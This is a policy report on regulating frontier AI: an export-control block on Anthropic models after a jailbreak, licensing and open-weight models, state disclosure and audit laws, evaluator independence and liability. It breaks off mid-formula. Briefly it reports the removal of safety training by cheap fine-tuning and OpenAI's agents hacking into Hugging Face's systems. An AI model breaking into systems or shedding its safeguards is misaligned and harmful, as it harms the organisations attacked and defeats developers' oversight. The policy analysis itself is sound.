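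The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce told one company in a private letter that it needed an export licence, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one of the provisions Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners everywhere. Regulators had also treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls, and using Fable over the internet looks similar.

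Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests. Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. At the time of the first clearance, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy the government. The letter ending the controls recorded Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases for future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

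The order differed at almost every step from what Anthropic had proposed only days before.

| | The June order | Anthropic's framework with all its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for acting | The department's own view of the risk | One of four listed violations |
| Evidence given to the lab | A spoken account of a jailbreak | Written reports and evaluations |
| Who decides | Commerce, without review by other departments | A judge, at an agency's request |
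| Time limit | None | Fast-track or temporary orders in emergencies |
| Challenge in court | Export law rules out most ordinary challenges | Expedited review |

The episode shows that the American government could already block a model without a licensing law, but it had no published standard that a lab could try to meet beforehand. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the president's officially voluntary arrangement for sharing models before release. OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, and Altman objected to officials "picking the customers".

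### How incumbents could gain

Delay usually favours established labs, because they can keep selling their last approved model while they wait for approval of the next. But it can also hurt the leading lab. If that lab's best model stays ahead for six months, a two-month review uses up a third of the lead, which the labs just behind would welcome.

The more discretion officials have, the more a company gains from having allies in government. Anthropic had few in June 2026. The Pentagon had already labelled it a supply-chain risk, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. An incumbent that asks for government power to block models therefore can't be sure of controlling how that power is used, and Anthropic's request looks riskier for the company than critics usually acknowledge.

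The June order also shows how officials can come to rely on a company's information. The report behind it came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power but also develops its own models. Those interests don't make the report wrong, but a regulator that relies on such tips needs engineers who can check them. In a worse example from aviation, the FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the plane in 2019.

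Standards may be the least visible way for a company to gain from regulation. After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it hopes will become the basis of industry-wide rules. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. These criteria don't obviously favour large companies. But Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock, and a company with 30 employees would struggle if regulators came to expect the same of everyone.

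### Why a lab might want a judge

Anthropic has good public-spirited reasons to want courts involved. A government that can switch off a model privately could use the threat to punish a critic or to make a lab drop its restrictions on surveillance. A judge would require evidence, and other labs could learn from a published ruling what the law requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have to keep issuing one-off private orders.

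A lab that cared only about money would also want the agency to have to go to court to block a model. Under a licensing regime, the lab earns nothing from a new model until officials approve it. If the agency has to sue, the lab can keep selling the model during the case. For a model that brings in $500 million a month, a four-month case would allow $2 billion in sales, enough to cover very large legal fees. A startup couldn't afford such a case and might withdraw its model.

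Anthropic published its framework before Commerce blocked its models, which is some evidence that the block was not its only reason for wanting courts involved. But it was already fighting the Pentagon in court by then, so it had reason to fear official discretion. A better guide to a lab's motives is whether it will accept a temporary block while the case is heard, because that removes most of the profit from delay. Anthropic's framework includes such a block, but only as an option and only when a catastrophe is imminent.

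## Open-weight and academic models under a licensing regime

A lab that sells access to a model can alter it or switch it off at any time, but the publisher of an open-weight model gives up that control when it releases the weights. The publisher therefore cannot meet some licence conditions that a closed lab could meet by spending money.

### What a publisher of weights cannot promise

Anthropic could obey the June 2026 order by shutting its models down, but a developer that deleted open weights from its website would not remove the copies others had already downloaded. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter signed by more than 200 companies and other organisations in defence of open models, concedes this and adds that modified versions are difficult to trace.

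The publisher of an open-weight model also cannot monitor its users. A closed lab can see that a customer keeps asking how to grow a dangerous virus and close the account, but someone who runs a downloaded model on private machines can ask it anything without the publisher knowing.

Safeguards don't reliably survive release either. Fine-tuning a model, or training it further on new data, can teach it to stop refusing dangerous requests. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. A publisher also can't answer for copies that other people modify or build into their own software, because it doesn't know who most of those people are.

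A law could shift some of these duties to cloud companies, since the largest models need more hardware than most people own. But that would not cover anyone who owns enough hardware.

### The shutdown and derivative clauses of SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Developers would not have needed the state's permission, so it was not a licensing law, but it contained conditions that a licensing agency might copy.

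The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The definition included "all copies and derivative models" on any computer in the possession of "a person", without saying which person. A developer could avoid the duty only by showing that it could rule out dangerous abilities. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that developers have no control over a model once others have downloaded it. Transformer's *Wiener* reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that the clause applied only to models in the developer's possession and promised to make this clear.

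In June, amendments to SB 1047 excluded derivatives outside the developer's control from the bill's shutdown duty, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which invests in open-source developers, complained that the original model lacked the same exclusion. Arguably the exclusion already covered copies of the original, because the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative. The August amendments settled the matter by limiting the duty to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

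It was harder to decide who should answer for a modified copy. Under the June version, the original developer remained responsible until someone else fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, almost a third of the computation needed for the bill to cover a model. The committee's analysts doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a large range of changes. They cited a leaked estimate that GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). OpenAI said that its models began to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is 65 million times less text than the GPT-4 estimate.

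In August Wiener added a second test, which counted someone who fine-tuned a model as a developer only if they spent at least $10 million on computing to do it. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from one of the bill's sponsors, explains that no agency could lower this figure. The change protected people who modify models cheaply, but not the original publisher, which still could not release a model if it or a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

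Read literally, the bill's final wording counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the $200 fine-tuning that strips a model of its safeguards. A court might still have held the publisher responsible, because the bill also covered harm that the original model had "materially enabled".

That phrase gave publishers a way to comply. Calvin says a publisher would not be responsible if a criminal could have made an equally dangerous model just as easily without the publisher's help. So a publisher could remove the safeguards itself before release and test what the model could then do. OpenAI did something like this in 2025 before publishing its gpt-oss models. It fine-tuned one of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity and concluded that even this version stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high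 capability.

These changes met the main objection to the shutdown clause, but open-source groups still wanted further changes. A week before the August amendments, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they supported the bill's goals but that it needed significant improvement to avoid harming open-source developers. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024), so no court had to decide how much care a publisher owes for copies it can't control.

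### What licensing would mean for a university

Few universities could spend $100 million on training one model, so a high threshold would exempt nearly all the training they do. But it would not protect research on models that other people publish. To find out how a model stores a fact, for example, a researcher has to examine its parameters and internal calculations, which a chat service doesn't show. Researchers also need a copy that stays the same, because they can't repeat an experiment on a model that its owner has since changed or withdrawn.

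Suppose a university laboratory wants to know whether AI can help doctors choose antibiotics. It downloads an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, which took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens of hospital notes. A common rule of thumb multiplies parameters by tokens by six:

6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10⁷ = 3 × 10²⁰ operations.

This is 100,000 times less than SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning, and would probably cost a few thousand dollars at most. The university would have had no duties as a developer under the final bill. Other laws could apply to it in several ways.

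| Duty | Would it reach the university? |
|---|---|
| Permission to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | No |
| Permission to modify a licensed model | Yes, unless the law exempts small changes |
| Permission to publish a derivative | Yes, if the university shares its version with other hospitals |
| Conditions that the publisher must impose on users | Yes, through the model's terms of use |
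| An order to stop using the original model | Yes, if the order extends to copies |

SB 1047's April version would have required publishers of some models to set "reasonable requirements" for developers of derivatives, a duty of the fourth kind.

But the greatest danger to the university is that the publisher cannot meet its own licence conditions and never releases the model, leaving the university with no duties but also no model to study. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who advised the Biden White House, similarly said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

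Amodei wants to exempt less capable models from testing, including those made by universities, and OpenAI wants to exempt researchers who work far from the frontier. Both exemptions cover what academics build, so they don't help the university in the example, which depends on a model that someone else built with far more money.

Academics disagreed about SB 1047. Researchers at several University of California campuses signed a statement against it, and CalChamber (2024), a business group that also opposed the bill, publicised the statement. Other academics signed the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, which urged the governor to sign the bill despite the signatories' differing views about it.

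### Irreversible release and marginal risk

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, because nobody can reverse a release and users can remove the safeguards. They suggested other ways to get many of the benefits of openness, such as releasing a model in stages or giving selected researchers special access. Special access might suit the antibiotics project, but a lab that chooses the researchers can turn away those most likely to embarrass it.

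In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei also fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well. In that case, having the same model would not help defenders much.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues answered the case for restriction by arguing that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add to what people could already do with closed models or a web search. If 5 of every 1,000 would-be attackers succeed using a search engine and 6 succeed with an open model, the model accounts for only one of the six successes. Most of the misuse studies they reviewed had not measured this difference. In related work, Bommasani and colleagues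 warned that making developers liable for what others do with their models would burden open models the most.

Measuring marginal risk can also count against openness. In 2024 most open models were too weak to help much more than a web search. If a closed model now has a dangerous ability but refuses to use it, an open model with the same ability and no working safeguards adds a lot of risk. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped with offensive hacking without refusing. An open model adds less risk if users can easily get round the closed model's safeguards, because the closed model is then dangerous too.

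Microsoft and the other signatories also defend open models on the grounds that many researchers can inspect them and find and fix flaws. They share Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about relying on a few models, and argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Amodei disagrees that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers, and wants tests before release to settle such questions. But laboratory tests can only show what a model is able to do, and whether attackers or defenders gain more also depends on factors such as how quickly hospitals update their software.

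### How far open models trail

Both sides need to know how long an open model takes to match the best closed one. Estimates from 2026 are all in months, though they vary with the test used.

| Source | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General ability since January | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
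| Epoch AI, October | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, bases its general estimate on an index that combines many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The newest estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which tested GLM-5.3, a later model in the GLM series.

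It isn't clear whether open models are catching up. They are on AISI's cyber tests, where the gap was wider, at 6 to 10 months, for most of 2025. But an earlier Epoch AI estimate put the general lag at three months, slightly less than the current estimate. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for. It suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months could really be nearly eight.

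A lag of this size weakens the case for a licensing regime that covers only closed models. If a closed model can hack into banks in January, a downloadable model may be able to by summer. The institute warns, according to The Decoder, that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare. A licence could still give them time to fix vulnerable software, but only months.

The leading open models in these tests also came from Chinese companies, and an American agency can't license their releases. If the agency refused licences to American publishers, researchers would probably turn to Chinese models, and criminals could too. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that penalising open models at home would let other countries take the lead in them. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work and hopes China would cooperate,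 at least against biological weapons.

### Where the labs stand

Meta has consistently opposed rules that could restrict open models. In 2024 one of its vice presidents wrote that SB 1047 would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In July 2026 Meta, Google and OpenAI signed the open-weights letter, asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". That wording leaves room for restrictions later.

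OpenAI's position has been less clear. Two days before the letter's date, Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as united in warning Washington about powerful open models, although an OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese progress was no argument against openness. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, later said that defenders would need "really superior models" to fend off attacks by open ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI sells such models. Lehane (2026) then called for mandatory safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, but said that they should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

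Lehane's reason is that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. This argument protects today's open models because they trail the frontier, but it leaves unresolved what should happen to one that catches up, which is the case that matters most for a licensing law.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. The Next Web reports that Kai-Fu Lee, who founded a Chinese company that makes open models, wrote that the missing names were "far more interesting" than the ones on the list. Other critics said that open models compete with Anthropic's business. They do, but many signatories also have a stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent computers to them. Amodei also agreed with much of the letter and said exactly where he differed, so his refusal to sign is weak evidence of a wish to suppress competitors.

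The mandatory tests that Anthropic does support give critics better grounds for suspicion. The same test can be much harder for an open model to pass than for a closed one. A closed model can pass because a filter blocks dangerous requests, whereas an open model has to be safe after someone has removed the filter. If the danger is real, there is a good reason for the difference, but it would still benefit Anthropic, which would gain customers whenever an open rival failed.

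Townhall argues that open models will catch up with closed ones unless Washington prevents it. Epoch AI's estimates give little support to the prediction that open models will catch up on their own. Whether a licensing regime would hold them back depends on how legislators write the licence.

### Licences that would leave room for open models

A licence would end open-weight publishing above the threshold, even for harmless models, if it required every large model to have a working recall mechanism, its developer to monitor all users, or its publisher to guarantee the behaviour of every derivative. Universities could keep the models they had already downloaded, unless the law also covered existing copies, but their research would fall further behind the frontier each year.

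Open publishing could continue if the agency instead tested each model once before release, with its safeguards removed, and approved it unless it added substantially to what criminals could already do. The shutdown duty would apply only to copies the developer controls, as in SB 1047's final version. Anyone fine-tuning an approved model on a small budget would need no licence, so the antibiotics project could go ahead without the university dealing with the agency.

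Even this licence would, as intended, stop the release of a dangerous open model. Legislators could then require the developer to let independent researchers study the model on secure computers, with someone other than the developer choosing who gets access. Anthropic also points to research on training models in separate modules, which might one day make releasing weights safer.

A company that sells access to a model can recover a $50 million testing fee from its customers, but a nonprofit that gives away its model's weights has no sales to recover it from. If legislators want such groups to keep publishing capable models, they will have to pay for the tests with public money or base the fee on revenue.

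## Disclosure duties and independent audits

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large labs publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and Illinois will also make them hire an outside auditor. No American state licenses frontier models. A lab gives up much less under these laws than it would under licensing, so its support for them is harder to interpret.

### What labs must publish

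Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but puts most of its duties on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft.

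When a large lab releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. A smaller developer above the compute threshold publishes only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large labs also send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state later amended it to resemble California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law exempts academic research at accredited New York universities, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

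The European Union's AI Act puts similar duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to fulfil them. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for developers. Labs that sign the code's safety chapter send their framework and a detailed report on each such model to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. A lab can refuse to sign, as Meta did, and show in some other way that it complies with the act.

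| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

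The New York Law Journal (2025) called New York's penalties "modest". A lab with annual revenue of $65 billion takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Its maximum European fine would be nearly $2 billion.

### Whether disclosure changes what labs do

The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but it wanted a law because some of them reported too little or too inconsistently. The law lets a lab use its system card, the document that labs usually publish with a new model, as its transparency report. A lab that already published a framework and system cards had little new to write for the public.

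Before SB 53, such a lab was free to withdraw its framework or quietly ignore it. It now risks a penalty if it does either, or if it misleads the public about whether it follows the framework. By the costly-signal argument discussed earlier, giving up that freedom can be evidence of sincerity even if the lab's behaviour doesn't change at first.

But the lab can still weaken its framework. Suppose it has promised not to release any model that could guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus, then finds that its new model can. It could replace the promise with one to monitor users more closely, publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, and release the model. Publishing the change may embarrass the lab, but the law allows it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the law "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no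 particular standards for what labs disclose.

The rules on reporting incidents have a similar weakness. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the attack only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Lehane has since said that a lab should have to notify the victim promptly when its models break into another organisation's systems.

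Legislators weakened SB 53 to try to satisfy its opponents. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. They also kept labs' risk assessments of internal models out of public view.

### Estimates of the cost

Published estimates of what these laws cost are rare and rough. In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used language models to estimate the work that several AI bills would require. For an early version of the RAISE Act, the estimates ranged from roughly 1,000 to 3,000 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, 3,000 hours would cost $600,000, or 0.12% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. A language model's guess about an untried law is weak evidence, but even a cost ten times higher would be only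 about 1% of that company's revenue.

The best-known European cost estimates concern other kinds of AI. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated that a company selling a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality-management system. The Center for Data Innovation, whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used the study to predict that the AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. The study's researchers publicly disputed the calculation.

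Lehane (2026) of OpenAI raises a different concern about cost in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, warning that a patchwork of state laws would divert resources from safety, especially at startups and small companies. That is a reasonable worry about state AI laws in general, but a weak objection to these three because they put their most demanding duties on large companies.

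### From hiring an auditor to acting on the report

Illinois's SB 315 largely follows the California and New York laws but also requires an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state's House of Representatives passed it by 110 votes to none, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the lab chooses its auditor and pays for the audit. The payment can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier-model safety. It has a right to see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the lab's public documents, but the lab can make it read them on the premises and restrict its note-taking.

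The auditor then reports whether the lab has substantially complied with its framework and its publication duties, describes any material departures, and assesses the lab's internal controls. The lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. State officials receive the redacted copy too, so they may have trouble judging whether the lab removed something important.

The attorney general could use a bad report in a lawsuit accusing the lab of breaking its own framework. But a bad report doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, and the law gives nobody the power to stop a release because of it.

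California took almost the opposite approach by regulating auditors without requiring audits. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state from 2029, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. Its independence rules, described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, bar auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or taking a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Auditors also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company within the past 12 months.

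SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of evaluators, called independent verification organizations. Labs have some reason to hire one, because an audit may help them defend against lawsuits over harm. On 18 September, Newsom issued an order that moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing these organizations inside frontier labs.

The evaluator in Anthropic's June 2026 framework would have a broader job than the Illinois auditor. It would have access to the lab's most capable models and could question the lab about them. It would then state in a published review whether it agreed with the lab's assessment of each major risk. The lab couldn't stop it from publishing criticism, except to protect confidential information.

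| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a lab have an audit? | Yes, every year | No | Yes, regularly |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The lab | The lab, if it wants an audit | The lab, unless the government assigns one |
| What does the evaluator judge? | Compliance and internal controls | Compliance, though the higher tier can go further | Whether the lab's view of the risks is sound |
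| What can follow a bad result? | A lawsuit for penalties | No penalty under these laws | Fines or a block on further releases |

Other legislators are considering similar rules. A draft federal bill would have the government license evaluators, and a Virginia law orders officials to study the idea (DLA Piper, 2026).

### Keeping a promise and making a good one

The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a lab has done what it promised. If a lab's framework said it would test each model's knowledge of biological weapons with 20 multiple-choice questions, the auditor could look up the records, confirm that the lab asked all 20, and report full compliance. A different evaluator, whose job was to judge the framework itself, would ask whether the test was adequate, since 20 questions probably couldn't reveal much about a model's ability to help a terrorist.

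Two competent auditors checking a lab's compliance with its own framework should reach the same conclusion from the same records, and the lab can't easily complain that they applied an unfamiliar standard. But this kind of audit may reward labs for promising less. A lab that promises 50 difficult tests and completes 48 has to explain why it departed from its framework, while a lab that promises five easy tests and completes them gets a clean report.

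An evaluator that judges whether a framework is adequate avoids that problem, but it has to use its own judgement because, as Stanford critics of licensing had pointed out, there was no agreed standard for a safe model. If it learned the job by examining three or four large labs, it may regard their methods as normal and a newcomer's unfamiliar method as inadequate. This kind of audit is more useful, but it could also more easily favour incumbents.

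California's higher tier is meant to allow such judgements. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* calls the tier's members "effectively super-auditors", able to assess whether a model exceeds the legal minimum. Since no lab has to hire one, the labs with the weakest safety practices will probably be the last to do so.

### How audits could shut out rivals

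Critics most often mention the fixed cost of an audit. The first audits under SB 315 aren't due until 2028, so their price is unknown. The American Conservative says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which gives some idea of what a large lab might spend. That averages $200 million a year, which is about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at the rate reported in August 2026 but would be 40% of the revenue of a lab that had just crossed the $500 million threshold. A smaller lab would presumably need a smaller team, and SB 315 requires much less than this arrangement.

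Illinois also requires each large lab to pay a "pro rata share" of the cost of administering the law. The text leaves unclear whether shares are equal or based on size. If five labs split a cost of $5 million equally, each would pay $1 million regardless of revenue. That is too little to keep anyone out of the market, but under a federal law with the same wording and an expensive agency, the charge could be large enough to do so.

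A shortage of evaluators may be a bigger obstacle than their fees. An earlier version of SB 53 required audits but delayed them until 2030 so that a "nascent industry" of AI auditors could grow, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic also concedes that a mature market for independent evaluation doesn't exist yet. Suppose five qualified evaluators can each examine two labs a year. If four large labs hire two evaluators each, all other companies have to compete for the remaining two of the ten places.

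The harm to a newcomer depends on what happens to a company that can't find an evaluator. In Illinois, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation but can keep selling its model. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could stop it from releasing further models until it had completed the evaluation, so the shortage could delay its next product by months. Under the EU's code, a lab that searches early and still finds no qualified outside evaluator, for instance after a public call lasting 20 working days, may release its model without one. This exception protects newcomers, but it gives a lab that doesn't want an evaluator little reason to search hard.

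Rules about who may work as an evaluator can worsen the shortage. People who understand frontier models often learned about them at a frontier lab, so a long ban on auditing a former employer would disqualify many of the best candidates. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California bills, arguing that separate state standards would fragment the rules before national and international ones had settled. If it is right, a small evaluator might have to qualify several times to work across the country, which a large accounting firm could do easily.

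### The dispute over METR and Accenture

Evaluators can also be too close to the companies they examine. The American Conservative says the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to Anthropic and to him. Its first example is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and investigated the Hugging Face attack. The magazine says METR gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister.

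METR's stated policy is not to accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it computing credits and free access to their models. In 2024 it announced $17 million in support through the Audacious Project, which brings large donors together. The policy is a good answer to the suspicion that Anthropic pays METR for favourable reviews, but it doesn't address the complaint about donors.

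That complaint is fairly weak as it stands. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) before he joined Anthropic, and the magazine doesn't identify any finding that a donor influenced. The investigation it mentions was into OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, so a bias towards Anthropic would more likely have made METR too harsh than too lenient. Such a bias would still matter to OpenAI, and more so if a law gave METR's findings legal force.

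METR's dependence on access is a more serious weakness. A lab that disliked a critical report could decline to share its next model, and METR can do much less useful work without the models. An evaluator may therefore worry about annoying a lab even if it takes no money from it. SB 315 would reduce this problem by giving the auditor a lab has hired a legal right to access, but the lab could still hire a different auditor the following year.

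Accenture's position is different because it is a business partner of Anthropic as well as a reported evaluator. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to sell Claude to large businesses, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it. If Accenture found that Claude was dangerous, its own customers might cancel their projects. The evaluation contract probably matters less to the firm, since $200 million a year is only about 0.3% of its revenue, but the managers who run the contract would hate to lose it.

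The article includes no reply from Anthropic, Accenture or METR, and it doesn't explain what the contract requires. Accenture could reasonably say that large accounting firms have audited and advised big companies for decades, with separate teams for each job. But that arrangement failed badly at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Congress responded by banning auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit.

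AB 1405's rule on business interests might disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic for compliance with California law. SB 315 is less clear because it forbids a "financial interest" in the other party but doesn't specify whether a partnership to sell the lab's products counts. Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluator shouldn't have a financial interest in the lab, and disclosing the evaluator's funding is listed as a possible safeguard. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing the terms of the contract.

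### Evaluator shopping

A lab that chooses its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. Suppose a model is dangerous and any competent evaluator has an 80% chance of noticing. If the lab must publish the first evaluator's verdict, the model has a 20% chance of passing. But if the lab can consult three evaluators privately and publish only the most favourable review, the chance that at least one of them misses the danger is

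1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

This assumes that evaluators make mistakes independently, but not that any of them is dishonest. Over time the incentives make things worse, because evaluators who find fewer problems get more work. SB 315 requires a lab to publish the report of the auditor it hires, but not to name the auditors it interviewed and rejected.

Anthropic discusses this danger in its framework and suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning. Highly rated evaluators could then be assigned to labs at random, at least when the stakes are high. Anthropic also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund or from public money, so that no single lab controls an evaluator's income.

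Random assignment and pooled payment have worked in pollution audits. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested them in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Auditors often reported that a factory was just within the legal limit when it was above it. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

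This would be harder to do with frontier labs. Gujarat had many auditors and an agreed way to measure smoke, so an official could check an auditor's figure by measuring again. There are only a handful of AI evaluators, so random assignment might send a specialist in cyberattacks to judge a model's knowledge of biological viruses. A shared fund could also give the biggest contributors influence over which evaluators survive, unless someone independent ran it.

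Anthropic's framework also allows for a government evaluator, which wouldn't depend on labs for business. OpenAI wants the federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead the testing of the most advanced models, partly because federal experts can see classified information. Those experts would still need salaries high enough to compete with the labs, and protection from politicians who wanted a particular result.

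## Liability for harm

Licences, tests and audits cost a company money before its model has harmed anyone. Liability makes the company pay after harm occurs, so a company whose models do no harm may spend little beyond legal fees and insurance. Some critics of the labs prefer liability to new regulation for this reason.

### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbours

Under the law of negligence, victims must show that a company failed to take reasonable care. An American judge, Learned Hand, gave the usual economic account of reasonable care in 1947. A company is careless if it skips a precaution for which

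B < P × L,

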